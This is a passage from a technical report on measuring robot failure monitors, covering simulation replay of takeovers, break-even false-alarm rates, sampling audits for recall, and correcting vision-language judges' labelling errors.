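Another option is to halt the real robot and let a simulated one continue. Waymo did this when it tested self-driving cars with trained operators who could take over. A takeover might prevent a collision and so hide a mistake by the car. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) therefore loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulator and ran the same version of the driving software from the moment of takeover. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

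More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts over about 6.1 million miles, in which there were also 18 real contacts. A log of only the real contacts would have left out more than half of these events. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because people react differently to the same situation and the model gave only one reaction for each. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that Waymo checked the simulator against real cars on a closed course, for example to confirm that hard braking matched.

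Replay is harder for a robot arm than for a car. The car's simulation has to predict a few seconds of driving, but an arm may handle an object for another minute, and the result can depend on friction or a slight tilt that no sensor recorded. Before relying on replay, an operator can take episodes that ran to the end, restore states from them in simulation, and check how often the simulated outcome matches the real one.

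| Method | What it assumes | Preventable failures in the example | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Similar work later, and nobody reacts to alarms | Up to 80 | Only where every likely failure is tolerable |
| Passing 10% of alarms | A random draw, and no intervention afterwards | Up to 8 | High-hazard alarms never pass |
| Replay | The saved state and the simulator reproduce what matters | None | No physical risk, but an inaccurate replay can mislead |

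### RESCUE and the point of no return

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, applied replay to robot monitors entirely in simulation. They ran the policies OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on tasks from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus for 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They restored 10,083 of these states and ran 128,340 branches from them, each continuing the episode with small random changes to the robot's actions.

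In some branches the policy continued. In others the robot first ran a fixed recovery routine, pausing, releasing any object it was holding and drawing back. Each state had at least four branches for each option, and states near the decision limit had 16. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least 50%, so two successes in four were not enough. An episode's recoverability horizon is its latest recoverable state, which depends on the time remaining and on what the robot can do in response.

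On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes. Only 14 of these failures had a state from which simply continuing was likely enough to work, and their median horizon was step 44 of 220. With the recovery routine, 33 of the 66 had a recoverable state, and their median horizon was step 64. But for two versions of OpenVLA-OFT weakened with random movements, the routine reduced the number of failed episodes with a recoverable state, from 50 to 43 of 51 failures for one version and from 51 to 41 of 87 for the other.

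These branches also show that whether the robot would have failed if left alone is often a matter of probability. If 5 of 16 continuations from the moment of an alarm succeed, the alarm had about a 69% chance of being right. Letting a robot in the field continue after an alarm reveals only one of those outcomes.

This method is valid only if a restored state behaves like the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random seeds, and all 3,000 reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But when they ran a stricter test without random changes, they found that the policy was receiving the wrong observations in tasks with sensor noise. They corrected the fault and reran the affected branches. An operator should therefore compare the camera images and other inputs as well as the robot's movements.

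### Deriving the break-even false-alarm rate

A correct alarm can still cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a robot that stops at every alarm, resets and tries again until it completes a task. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a step, c, so that a successful episode of median length costs 0.1. The other quantities are:

- p, the failure prevalence
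- d, the share of failures with an alarm, which is the recall
- t_d, the average step of those alarms, and T_f, the step at which those episodes would have ended
- f, the false-alarm rate
- t_fa, the average step of the false alarms, and T_s, the step at which those episodes would have succeeded
- C, the expected cost of completing a task if the robot never stops early.

A failed attempt requires a reset and another attempt in any case. Stopping it early saves only the remaining steps, so the average saving per attempt is

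p × d × c(T_f − t_d).

A false alarm discards an attempt that would have succeeded. The robot has to reset and start again, at a cost of 1 + C, but avoids the remaining steps of the old attempt. The average loss per attempt is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

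C is the right cost for the new attempt because stopping on alarms and never stopping cost the same at break-even. Acting on alarms saves money below f* and loses money above it.

One of the monitors counted the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between checks. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, p was 0.1372, d was 0.879 and C was 0.2972. Failed episodes ended at step 220, and alarms in them came at step 133 on average. False alarms came at step 61.9 on average, in episodes that would have succeeded at step 116. The median successful episode took 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, or 0.00103.

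- Each detected failure saves 0.00103 × 87 = 0.090 resets.
- Each false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.00103 × 54.1 = 1.241 resets.
- The break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 = 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would detect about 121 failures, saving 11 resets, but it would also raise about 63 false alarms, losing 78. The net loss is 67 resets over the roughly 800 attempts that succeed, or 0.0835 per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139). Even a monitor that detected every failure at step 0 would break even on these tasks at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8 to 3.3%.

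### Why good detection scores did not mean lower cost

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged their monitors by five measures of detection and timing, including AUROC and AUCPDT. They made 15 comparisons, each pairing a monitor with a set of test episodes. Of the 75 results, 61 favoured the monitor, but acting on the alarms did not clearly cost less than never stopping in any of the 15 comparisons. The comparisons share data, so they are not independent tests.

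Run length accounts for some of the high scores. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, so a score based only on length had an AUROC of 1.000. The gripper-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when only the early part of each run was used.

A high AUROC did not guarantee few false alarms either. The researchers set thresholds on separate validation episodes, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the test episodes, the gripper-movement monitor's rate was 7.25% with OpenVLA-OFT and 7.04% with π0.5. A monitor modelled on SAFE ranked failures well but raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful episodes, because its threshold did not transfer to the test episodes. Using it added 0.50 resets per completed task. A monitor based on disagreement between sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%. By the central estimate, acting on its alarms still required slightly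 more resets per completed task than never stopping.

Late alarms reduced the savings. When the policy simply continued, every monitor raised its alarm after the recoverability horizon in more than half of the failures for which the alarm time and the horizon were both known. A random alarm would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. Much of the delay therefore reflects how early the horizon falls.

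Responding to the same alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the main tests still showed no saving. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) expresses the benefit of an intervention as the number of detected cases multiplied by the share it prevents. For example, if the monitor detects 80 failures across the fleet and the recovery routine prevents half of them, the benefit is 40 prevented failures, whatever the monitor's AUROC.

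Stopping on alarms reduced resets in some tests where failures were common. With the two weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, stopping on the SAFE-style monitor's alarms required fewer resets than never stopping in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came in a test where 34% of episodes failed. At that prevalence, p/(1 − p) is 0.52 instead of 0.16, so a monitor with the same recall and timing can raise roughly three times as many false alarms before stopping requires more resets than never stopping. However, high prevalence did not guarantee a reduction. On the weaker of the two versions, stopping on the gripper-movement monitor's alarms still added 0.26 resets.

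The costs are assumed, not measured on a working fleet. Raising the cost of a median successful episode from 0.05 to 0.5 resets left the gripper-movement monitor's result negative, but neither value includes damage. All 262 failures were timeouts, so stopping one early could save only time. Stopping a robot before it drops glass or crushes a parcel may save much more. The tests covered only two policies and one recovery routine, and used no real hardware.

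### Applying the break-even rule to a fleet

The formula uses p, d and f, which require the outcomes of alarmed episodes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could calculate them because their original episodes continued after alarms, as in shadow mode. An operator whose robots always halt doesn't have these figures.

With the same costs and timings, the example fleet's break-even false-alarm rate would be about 0.07%, because only 1% of its episodes fail. That allows about 7 false alarms in 9,900 successes, but the fleet has 495. If all its failures were harmless timeouts, the operator should not reset the robot at every alarm.

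If failures cause damage, the operator can use precision to work out how much a caught failure must save. Acting on alarms pays when

saving per caught failure > cost per false alarm × (1 − precision) / precision.

At a precision of 14%, and if each false alarm takes as much time as about 1.1 resets, a caught failure must save about 7 resets' worth of time for acting on the alarms to break even. The 58 passed alarms give a precision interval of 7 to 25%, which puts the break-even saving between about 3 and 14 resets. If a reset takes five minutes and each caught failure avoids an hour of cleaning up, the saving is 12 resets. Acting on the alarms then probably saves time overall, provided they come early enough to prevent the mess, but 58 outcomes are too few to be sure.

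## Auditing recorded runs by hand after the fact

An operator can measure a monitor's precision by letting episodes continue after an alarm. To estimate recall, the operator also has to find out how many silent episodes failed. The direct way is an audit, in which people watch a chosen sample of recordings and label how each episode ended. In this section, the example fleet has run in shadow mode, and reviewers have labelled all 575 alarmed episodes and found 80 failures. The other 20 failures are somewhere among the 9,425 silent episodes.

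### Why labels on alarms alone leave recall unknown

Two fleets with the same alarms can have different numbers of misses, so labels on alarms alone cannot give recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that picks items from a large collection for people to review, such as a search that selects documents for lawyers. If only the selected items are labeled, any valid upper limit on the number of missed items must allow for every unselected item being relevant. For the fleet, the 575 labels are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 9,425 misses, so recall could be anything from 0.8% to 100%.

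Verification bias gets its name from medicine, where only some patients have the definitive test that verifies a diagnosis. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUROC for serious cardiac events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The models were predicting different outcomes in the two groups, which may explain part of the gap.

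According to Schubert and colleagues, doctors examine a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram mainly when something else worries them, such as the symptoms. Among the examined patients, a normal electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with disease. A robot log can show a similar pattern if staff review episodes without a monitor alarm only after hearing a crash.

The Begg–Greenes correction, which dates from 1983, estimates recall when reviewers have checked only some episodes. Write A and S for the numbers of alarmed and silent episodes, and a and s for the failure rates among the reviewed episodes of each kind. Then

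recall = (A × a) / (A × a + S × s).

The correction assumes that, among episodes with the same verdict from the monitor, the reviewed ones fail as often as the unreviewed ones. This assumption is badly wrong if, for example, staff review 200 silent episodes because something looked odd and find 10 of the 20 misses. The true recall is 80%, but the correction applies the 5% failure rate of the reviewed silent episodes to all 9,425 silent episodes, which gives 471 misses and a recall of 15%. Counting only the failures found in review gives 80 caught out of 90, or 89%.

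An evaluator can apply the correction separately to each task or site, which helps if the choice of episodes to audit depends only on the task or site. Choosing the episodes at random makes the assumption true by design.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

An audit of the example fleet could go as follows.

1. Fix the population: the dates, the robots, the policy version, the monitor version and its threshold. Every episode in the log belongs to it, including those with missing video.
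2. Wait until the outcomes are known. If customers have two weeks to complain, the audit starts two weeks after the last episode.
3. Draw alarmed and silent episodes at random, at rates chosen beforehand, and save each episode's probability of selection.
4. Hide the alarm, the score and the robot's own success check from the labellers, and mix alarmed and silent recordings in one queue.
5. Have the labellers compare each recording with the written end state and answer "success", "failure" or "cannot tell". A second person independently labels every failure, every unclear case and a random share of the successes.
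6. Weight each label by the inverse of its episode's selection probability.
7. Report an interval for recall as well as the estimate.

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar rules for checking a robot that scores its own attempts. An attempt succeeds only if the correct object rests in the container for a set time after release, within the deadline, and labellers do not see the robot's score. When auditing a monitor, a labeller who sees "no alarm" may watch less carefully, and the audit will then find too few of the monitor's misses.

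Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the evaluator fixes the monitor and the sampling rule before seeing any labels. If engineers study the misses and lower the threshold to catch them, they cannot use the same labels to evaluate the new threshold and must draw a new sample. An operator can compare several thresholds in one audit by listing them in advance, but this takes more labels. If reviewers find no misses, they need 299 labels to show that at most 1% of silent episodes failed for one threshold, or 528 labels per threshold for ten thresholds with separate samples.

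With selection probability πᵢ for episode i, the weighted estimate is

recall = Σ 1/πᵢ over labelled failures with an alarm ÷ Σ 1/πᵢ over all labelled failures.

In an audit of all 575 alarms and a random sample of 1,225 of the 9,425 silent episodes, each failure that raised an alarm counts once, and each failure found in the silent sample counts as 9,425/1,225 = 7.7 failures. If the reviewers find 80 failures among the alarms and three in the silent sample, the estimate is 23 misses across the whole log and a recall of 80/103, or 78%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 80/83, or 96%. At three minutes per recording, reviewing these 1,800 episodes once takes 90 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000.

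### What finding no misses can guarantee

An operator with less time might label 300 random silent episodes. A sample of that size would contain 0.6 misses on average, and about half of such samples would contain none. With no misses in the sample, the operator would estimate recall at 100%, even though the monitor does miss some failures.

If a share q of the silent episodes failed, the chance that n random ones include no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q for which this chance is still 5% is

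q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

an approximation known as the rule of three. With 300 labels and no misses, up to 1% of the silent episodes could have failed. That is 94 misses, so recall could be as low as 80/174, or 46%. This limit has 95% confidence, meaning that the method sets it too high in at most 5% of audits. A more exact calculation for sampling without replacement allows 92 misses, which makes little difference.

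Labelling only some of the alarms weakens the guarantee further, because the number of caught failures becomes uncertain too. If reviewers label 200 of the 575 alarms and find 28 failures, and again find no misses in 300 silent episodes, the guaranteed recall falls to about 32%. This calculation allows a 2.5% chance of error for the alarms and another 2.5% for the silent episodes.

To guarantee 80% recall, reviewers would have to rule out 21 or more misses, which means labeling about 1,250 random silent episodes and finding no failure. The monitor in the example fleet does have 80% recall, but it would fail this test about 94% of the time because the sample would include at least one of its 20 misses. A monitor therefore has to be considerably better than the target to pass reliably.

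No method of choosing recordings can reduce the work very far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits that must rule out m or more misses among N silent episodes. Write δ for the chance of wrongly ruling them out and β for the chance of failing to do so when there are no misses at all. Even an audit that chooses each recording in light of the labels so far needs, on average, at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

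labels on silent episodes when there are no misses. With both error rates at 5%, that is about 400 labels for the fleet.

A real audit with a similar design shows how wide the intervals can be. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI compilers and related software, used a filter to select 780 bug reports, of which reviewers confirmed 264 as relevant. Two people independently labelled three samples of 200 excluded reports, without seeing the model's decisions, and found 0, 3 and 1 missed reports. The study estimates about 45 misses in all, which gives a recall of 85%. The 95% interval is 14 to 111 misses, which corresponds to a recall of 70 to 95%.

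The same study tested whether at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. An equivalent test would be useless for a robot monitor, because even a monitor that never raises an alarm could pass it. If 1% of episodes fail, 99% of that monitor's silent episodes are successes.

### Using the monitor's score to choose recordings

Some silent episodes came close to the alarm threshold, and it seems sensible to review those first. Suppose that 925 of the fleet's silent episodes have high scores and include 15 of the misses, while the other 8,500 have low scores and include 5. The reviewers could label all the high-scoring episodes and a random sample of 300 low-scoring ones.

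The reviewers would find all 15 misses in the first group and, about five times out of six, none in the second, low-scoring group. The estimate is then 80/95, or 84%, which is close to the truth. But by the rule of three, up to 1% of the low-scoring episodes, or 85, could have failed. The guaranteed recall is therefore only 80/180, or 44%, slightly worse than with 300 random labels and no other work. About one time in six, the reviewers would find a miss in the low-scoring group. A single miss there counts as 28 and cuts the estimate to 65%.

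The table compares this with other ways to audit the silent episodes. The standard error measures how much the estimated number of misses would vary from one sample to another.

| Silent episodes labelled | Standard error (misses) | Possible result | Estimated recall | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 25 | No misses | 100% | 46% |
| 1,225 at random | 12 | 3 misses | 78% | 57% |
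| All 925 high-scoring and 300 low-scoring | 12 | 15 and 0 misses | 84% | 44% |
| 443 high-scoring and 782 low-scoring | 8 | 7 and 0 misses | 85% | 53% |

Labelling every high-scoring episode and 300 low-scoring ones is a poor use of 1,225 labels. A random sample of the same size would give a standard error no larger and a guarantee 13 points higher, because it would put about 1,105 labels in the low-scoring group, where most of the uncertainty lies.

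The last row shows the split with the smallest standard error. It gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's miss rate. This cuts the standard error by about a third compared with random sampling. An operator would have to estimate the miss rates beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot audit. The guarantee in this example is still lower than the random sample's, partly because it has to allow for error in two groups.

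The lower standard error comes from using the score to predict where the misses are. The guarantee has to hold even if that prediction is wrong and the misses are among the episodes the monitor scored as safe. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong object can produce such a miss. In Lee and Har's tests with relocated objects, one monitor usually gave failed runs lower scores than successful ones. Concentrating labels on that monitor's high scores would direct reviewers away from the failures.

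A calculated standard error can hide this problem completely. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) estimates the standard error of a weighted recall from the labelled failures. A failure adds nothing to this standard error if its episode was certain to be sampled. In the third row of the table, every failure found belongs to a fully labelled group, so the estimated recall is 84% with a standard error of zero. Yilmaz and colleagues warn of overconfidence in samples with no true positives and add a tiny constant to their formula. The constant prevents a value of exactly zero, but it doesn't account for the 85 possible misses. The operator should calculate the zero-miss bound for every group that is only partly labelled.

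An operator can group silent episodes by score, and also by whether the instruction differed from the usual one in that scene or whether the object was new. Auditing these groups may reveal misses that the score does not predict.

### Choosing recordings as the labels come in

A fixed plan wastes labels if the first guess about the miss rates is wrong, so several methods revise it during the audit. Their case against plain random sampling is strong. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, calculate that with random labels, the variance of a recall estimate is approximately

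recall × (1 − recall) / (number of labels × prevalence).

In a large fleet, if a monitor's recall is 80% and the prevalence is 1%, estimating that recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 6,400 labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it takes 64,000.

Marchant and Rubinstein use adaptive importance sampling. The evaluator draws a batch of items at random, favoring those whose labels should reduce the error most. People label the batch, and each label is weighted by the item's probability under plain random sampling divided by its actual probability. The evaluator then fits a statistical model to all the labels so far and uses its predictions of the remaining labels to set the probabilities for the next batch. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, and Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate converges to the true value as labels accumulate. This requires that every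 item that could affect the estimate keep some chance of selection.

With the same number of labels, the method had a lower average squared error than four alternatives, including plain random and stratified sampling. It was the best or competitive in six of seven test cases.

In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) report a larger saving. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods for equally good estimates. They tested it on image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. The method uses the labels collected so far to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to choose the next images to label, and repeats. With 100 labels, the variance of the estimates was 0.005, a standard error of about 7 points.

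These figures come with conditions that matter for robots. Poms and colleagues estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rather than recall alone. They also drew only from the highest-scoring images, in a range that widened with each batch, because most images of a rare category have high scores. By the same rule, the fleet's first batch would come from its 3,450 highest-scoring episodes, so it could not include a confident miss that scored below that range. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may undersample false negatives, but found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the slight bias. That trade is reasonable for comparing image classifiers but less suitable for a monitor audit, where the main aim is to find false negatives.

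Yilmaz and colleagues rely less on the model. To plan the sample, they average the model's predicted failure probability with 50%, at weights of 90% and 10%, so the probability they use is never below 5%. Under their formula for recall, even an episode with a predicted failure probability of zero gets at least 23% of the sampling probability of any other silent episode. They also decide separately whether to sample each episode, so they can include some with certainty. They found this more accurate than ordinary importance sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

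An operator who wants both a good estimate and a useful guarantee can split the labeling budget. Labeling a random sample of all silent episodes provides the guarantee, and using the scores to choose which other episodes to label makes the estimate more precise.

### When the labellers are wrong

All the guarantees above assume correct labels. When failures are rare, even careful labellers can make enough mistakes to distort the result. If they mistake 0.5% of successes for failures, a sample of 1,225 silent episodes will contain about six false misses and fewer than three real ones, and the estimated recall will be about 54% instead of 80%. Checking the nine or so silent episodes labelled as failures again removes most of these errors and takes less than half an hour.

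Overlooked failures are harder to correct because they are mixed in with more than a thousand genuine successes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their bound on missed items to imperfect labels, if the evaluator knows a minimum for the share of relevant items that labellers recognise. If that minimum is 80%, the upper bound on the miss rate after 300 labels with no misses found rises from 1% to 1.25%. That allows up to 118 misses, and the guaranteed recall falls from 46% to 40%.

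The evaluator can measure the share of failures that labellers recognise by adding recordings of known failures to the queue, such as those from earlier injection tests. If labellers recognise 47 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for this share is 84% to 98%. The added recordings should include subtle failures, since a labeller who spots every dropped cup may still miss a peg that is not fully seated. The evaluator must leave all the added recordings out of the recall estimate.

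Some recordings don't show what happened. A closed box may contain the wrong item, or the camera may not see a crack on the far side of a glass. If possible, someone should inspect the object. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate recall twice, counting the unclear episodes first as successes and then as failures, and report both results. A large difference means the fleet needs better cameras or a physical check more than extra labels.

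### Late complaints, deleted video and updates

Some failures come to light only after the audit closes. A complaint about a silent episode can't simply join the random sample, because it was not drawn at random. But it can still set a ceiling on recall. With T correct alarms and C confirmed misses, recall is at most T/(T + C). *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) applies this reasoning to content moderation, where a platform may later remove a post that it first left up. A recall target r is out of reach once

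C > T × (1 − r)/r.

Recall is below a 95% target if the confirmed misses exceed 5.3% of the correct alarms. The fleet has 80 correct alarms, so five confirmed misses are enough to show this. For an 80% target, it takes 21 confirmed misses. If few customers complain, the ceiling on recall is loose but still valid.

The complaints need checking, since a courier may have damaged the parcel after the robot packed it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* makes a similar allowance by discounting the number of later removals. It also warns that the ratio of misses to removals can rise without any change in quality, for instance when violations become less common. Comparing complaints about a busy December with alarms from a quiet January would similarly mislead a robot operator, who should instead count each complaint in the month when the episode took place.

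Storage is expensive, so a fleet may delete recordings after a few days, before anyone knows the outcome of the episode. The software should therefore decide at random, at the end of each episode, whether to keep its recording for the audit. If it keeps only episodes with alarms or complaints, the audit cannot find failures that the monitor missed and nobody reported.

A few lost recordings can greatly lower the recall that an audit guarantees. Suppose the reviewers draw 300 silent episodes, find no misses in 290 and cannot watch the other 10. If all 10 could be failures, the guaranteed recall falls from 46% to about 13%. If the loss is unrelated to the outcome, for example because a server was down for an afternoon, the evaluator can treat the 290 as a smaller random sample, and the guarantee falls by only about one percentage point. The evaluator cannot do this if a failure may have caused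 the loss, as when a collision cuts the camera's power.

Engineers may have updated the monitor or the policy by the time the labels are ready. A new monitor is easier to handle than a new policy, provided that the fleet saved all of the new monitor's inputs. The evaluator can run it on the labelled episodes and keep the original weights, since those depend on how the episodes were sampled. However, if the engineers used the misses to improve the new monitor, those labels will make it look better than it is, and the evaluator will need labelled episodes that the engineers have not seen.

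A new policy requires new episodes, because it may fail at different tasks or in different ways. An operator who updates the policy every two weeks and waits two weeks for complaints will always report recall for the previous version. Reviewers can label visible failures, such as drops, within a day, so the operator can report recall for those failures early. That figure is comparable only with past figures for the same kinds of failure after the same delay.

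### Published data from warehouse robots

Published work on warehouse robots includes many real episodes, but it does not appear to include an audit of what a deployed monitor missed. The closest is *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* by Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained a model called ARMOR to detect from video whether a robot failed and explain why. Two of their four datasets come from real warehouse operations in which a robot moved objects between containers. System logs provided the success and failure labels, and people wrote explanations for a smaller share of the episodes.

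ARMOR classified 73.3% of the test episodes correctly in one warehouse dataset and 72.5% in the other, while three general-purpose open models scored between 45 and 51%. Accuracy does not show how many failures a model missed. On the example fleet, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. The labels also come from the log, so if the log records a failed episode as a success, a model that correctly flags the failure is marked wrong.

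*ARMBench* (2023), the source of the second dataset, contains images and videos from a robot in an Amazon warehouse, with manually assigned labels for rare but costly defects such as picking up several objects at once or damaging the packaging. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot that puts items on fabric shelves. It counts dropped items, damage, and mismatches between the shelves and the inventory database among the defects that the system must minimise. A mismatch resembles a false success because the database may list an item in a bin where it isn't, and the error can remain undetected until somebody looks for the item.

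These datasets were built to train defect detectors or to measure how well a robot works. None of the three publications sets out to estimate a deployed monitor's recall by labelling a random sample of the episodes in which it raised no alarm. An operator with similar recordings could do so after running a monitor over them.

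## Using an automated judge and correcting its errors

Reviewing the example fleet's whole log by hand would take 500 hours. An automated judge, usually a vision-language model that receives the instruction and a recording of the finished episode, could label all 10,000 episodes instead. Judging a finished episode is easier than monitoring a live one because the judge can use the whole recording, including the final scene. But the judge makes mistakes, and when only one episode in a hundred fails, its false labels can easily outnumber the real failures. Before using its labels to estimate recall, the operator has to find out how often it is wrong and on which episodes.

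### How accurate judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, 1,176 of which failed. The recordings come from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated, and keep the labels their collectors gave them.

Six of the judges are general-purpose models, two are models trained for robot work, and five are specialised failure detectors. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. The mean covers 13 of the 14 sources, because the other contains only failures.

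| Judge | Type | Mean | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
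| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best judge gets roughly one attempt in four wrong. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in 2025, so newer models may do better.

On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no judge scored above 0.60, though Gemma scored 0.61 in a rerun. With only 124 assembly attempts, these scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

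Every specialised detector scored below every general model except the smallest. Each also scored below its base model, the general model it was trained from, although two of the five gaps were under half a point. Guardian, the detector of Pacaud and colleagues, nearly matched its base model (0.627 versus 0.629), but only because the test included two sources from its developers. On the other 11 sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639.

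A useless judge can appear accurate on a test set made up mostly of failures. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy was 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labeled all 30 failed attempts as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successful ones.

Navasardyan and colleagues also report a bias towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's written reasoning describes the apple as visible in the bowl. This finding comes from an informal reading of some of one model's errors, and the researchers say it has no statistical support. Two other models, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, lean heavily towards "failure" instead. Gemma's reasoning was longer on average for its wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for its right ones (1,464).

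Two attempts to improve the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of the best three judges scored 0.78 on the pooled attempts, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's mean by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 labels but made 160 correct ones wrong.

### Natural, staged and synthetic failures

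Navasardyan and colleagues describe 75% of the failures as natural, meaning that nobody arranged them, but by their own counts the natural sources account for 72% of the failures and 75% of the attempts. The table shows that those failures are a mixed group.

| Origin of the failures | Sources | Failures | Gemini 3 Flash, by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, policy on a real robot | 4 | 337 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.84, 0.89 |
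| Natural, person driving a real robot | 2 | 211 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Natural, policy in simulation | 2 | 300 | 0.72, 0.82 |
| Staged by a person or script | 3 | 168 | 0.67, 0.90 (third has no successes) |
| Synthetic | 2 | 100 | 0.79, 0.86 |
| Undocumented | 1 | 60 | 0.83 |

Only the failures in the first row, 29% of the total, resemble those a working fleet produces. Even in that row, 61 of the 67 failures from one source are timeouts.

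In these scores, a judge's accuracy on one source is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, even when both contain natural failures. The scores can't establish whether natural failures are harder to judge than staged or synthetic ones, because the sources also differ in robot, camera and task, and only two or three of them are staged or synthetic. One of the two synthetic sources is only loosely synthetic, since it consists of real clips that somebody had scored for quality.

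Judging is probably easier on the benchmark than on a fleet's log, which contains more ambiguous outcomes. Several of the benchmark's subsets leave out such outcomes, including attempts that an operator rated "suboptimal" or that made partial progress, and the researchers manually checked about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced the ambiguous cases they found. The benchmark may also be harder in one way, because one staged source counts an episode as a failure if any frame shows an anomaly. A judge that considers only the final outcome would be marked wrong on a slip that the robot corrected. A fleet operator should therefore test a judge on the fleet's own recordings, labelled under its written definition of failure.

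The judge's accuracy also depends on its settings. Gemini recognised 12 of 30 scripted kitchen failures in one set of runs and 17 in another. The operator should settle on a model version, prompt and video settings before measuring the judge's error rates, and remeasure those rates after any change.

### What judge errors do to recall

Suppose that a judge labels every episode in the example fleet. It correctly labels all the successes and 72 (90%) of the 80 failures that the monitor caught, but only 4 (20%) of the 20 failures that the monitor missed. The monitor's apparent recall is then 72/76, or about 95%, while its true recall is 80%.

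Now suppose that the judge also labels 10% of successes as failures, and that this rate is the same whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. The average counts are as follows.

| | True failures flagged by the judge | Successes flagged by the judge | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 72 | 49.5 | 121.5 |
| No alarm | 4 | 940.5 | 944.5 |

The apparent recall is 121.5/1,066, or about 11%. The judge's errors on successes now almost entirely determine the result, because nearly all successes are in silent episodes. This hypothetical judge recognises 76% of all failures and 90% of successes. Its balanced accuracy is 0.83, higher than the mean of any judge in FailBench.

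### Correcting for known error rates

An operator who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the totals. Call the share of failures that the judge recognises its sensitivity, Se, and the share of successes that it recognises its specificity, Sp. In a group of G episodes with F failures, the judge will on average flag

K = Se × F + (1 − Sp) × (G − F).

Solving for F gives

F = [K − (1 − Sp) × G] / (Se + Sp − 1).

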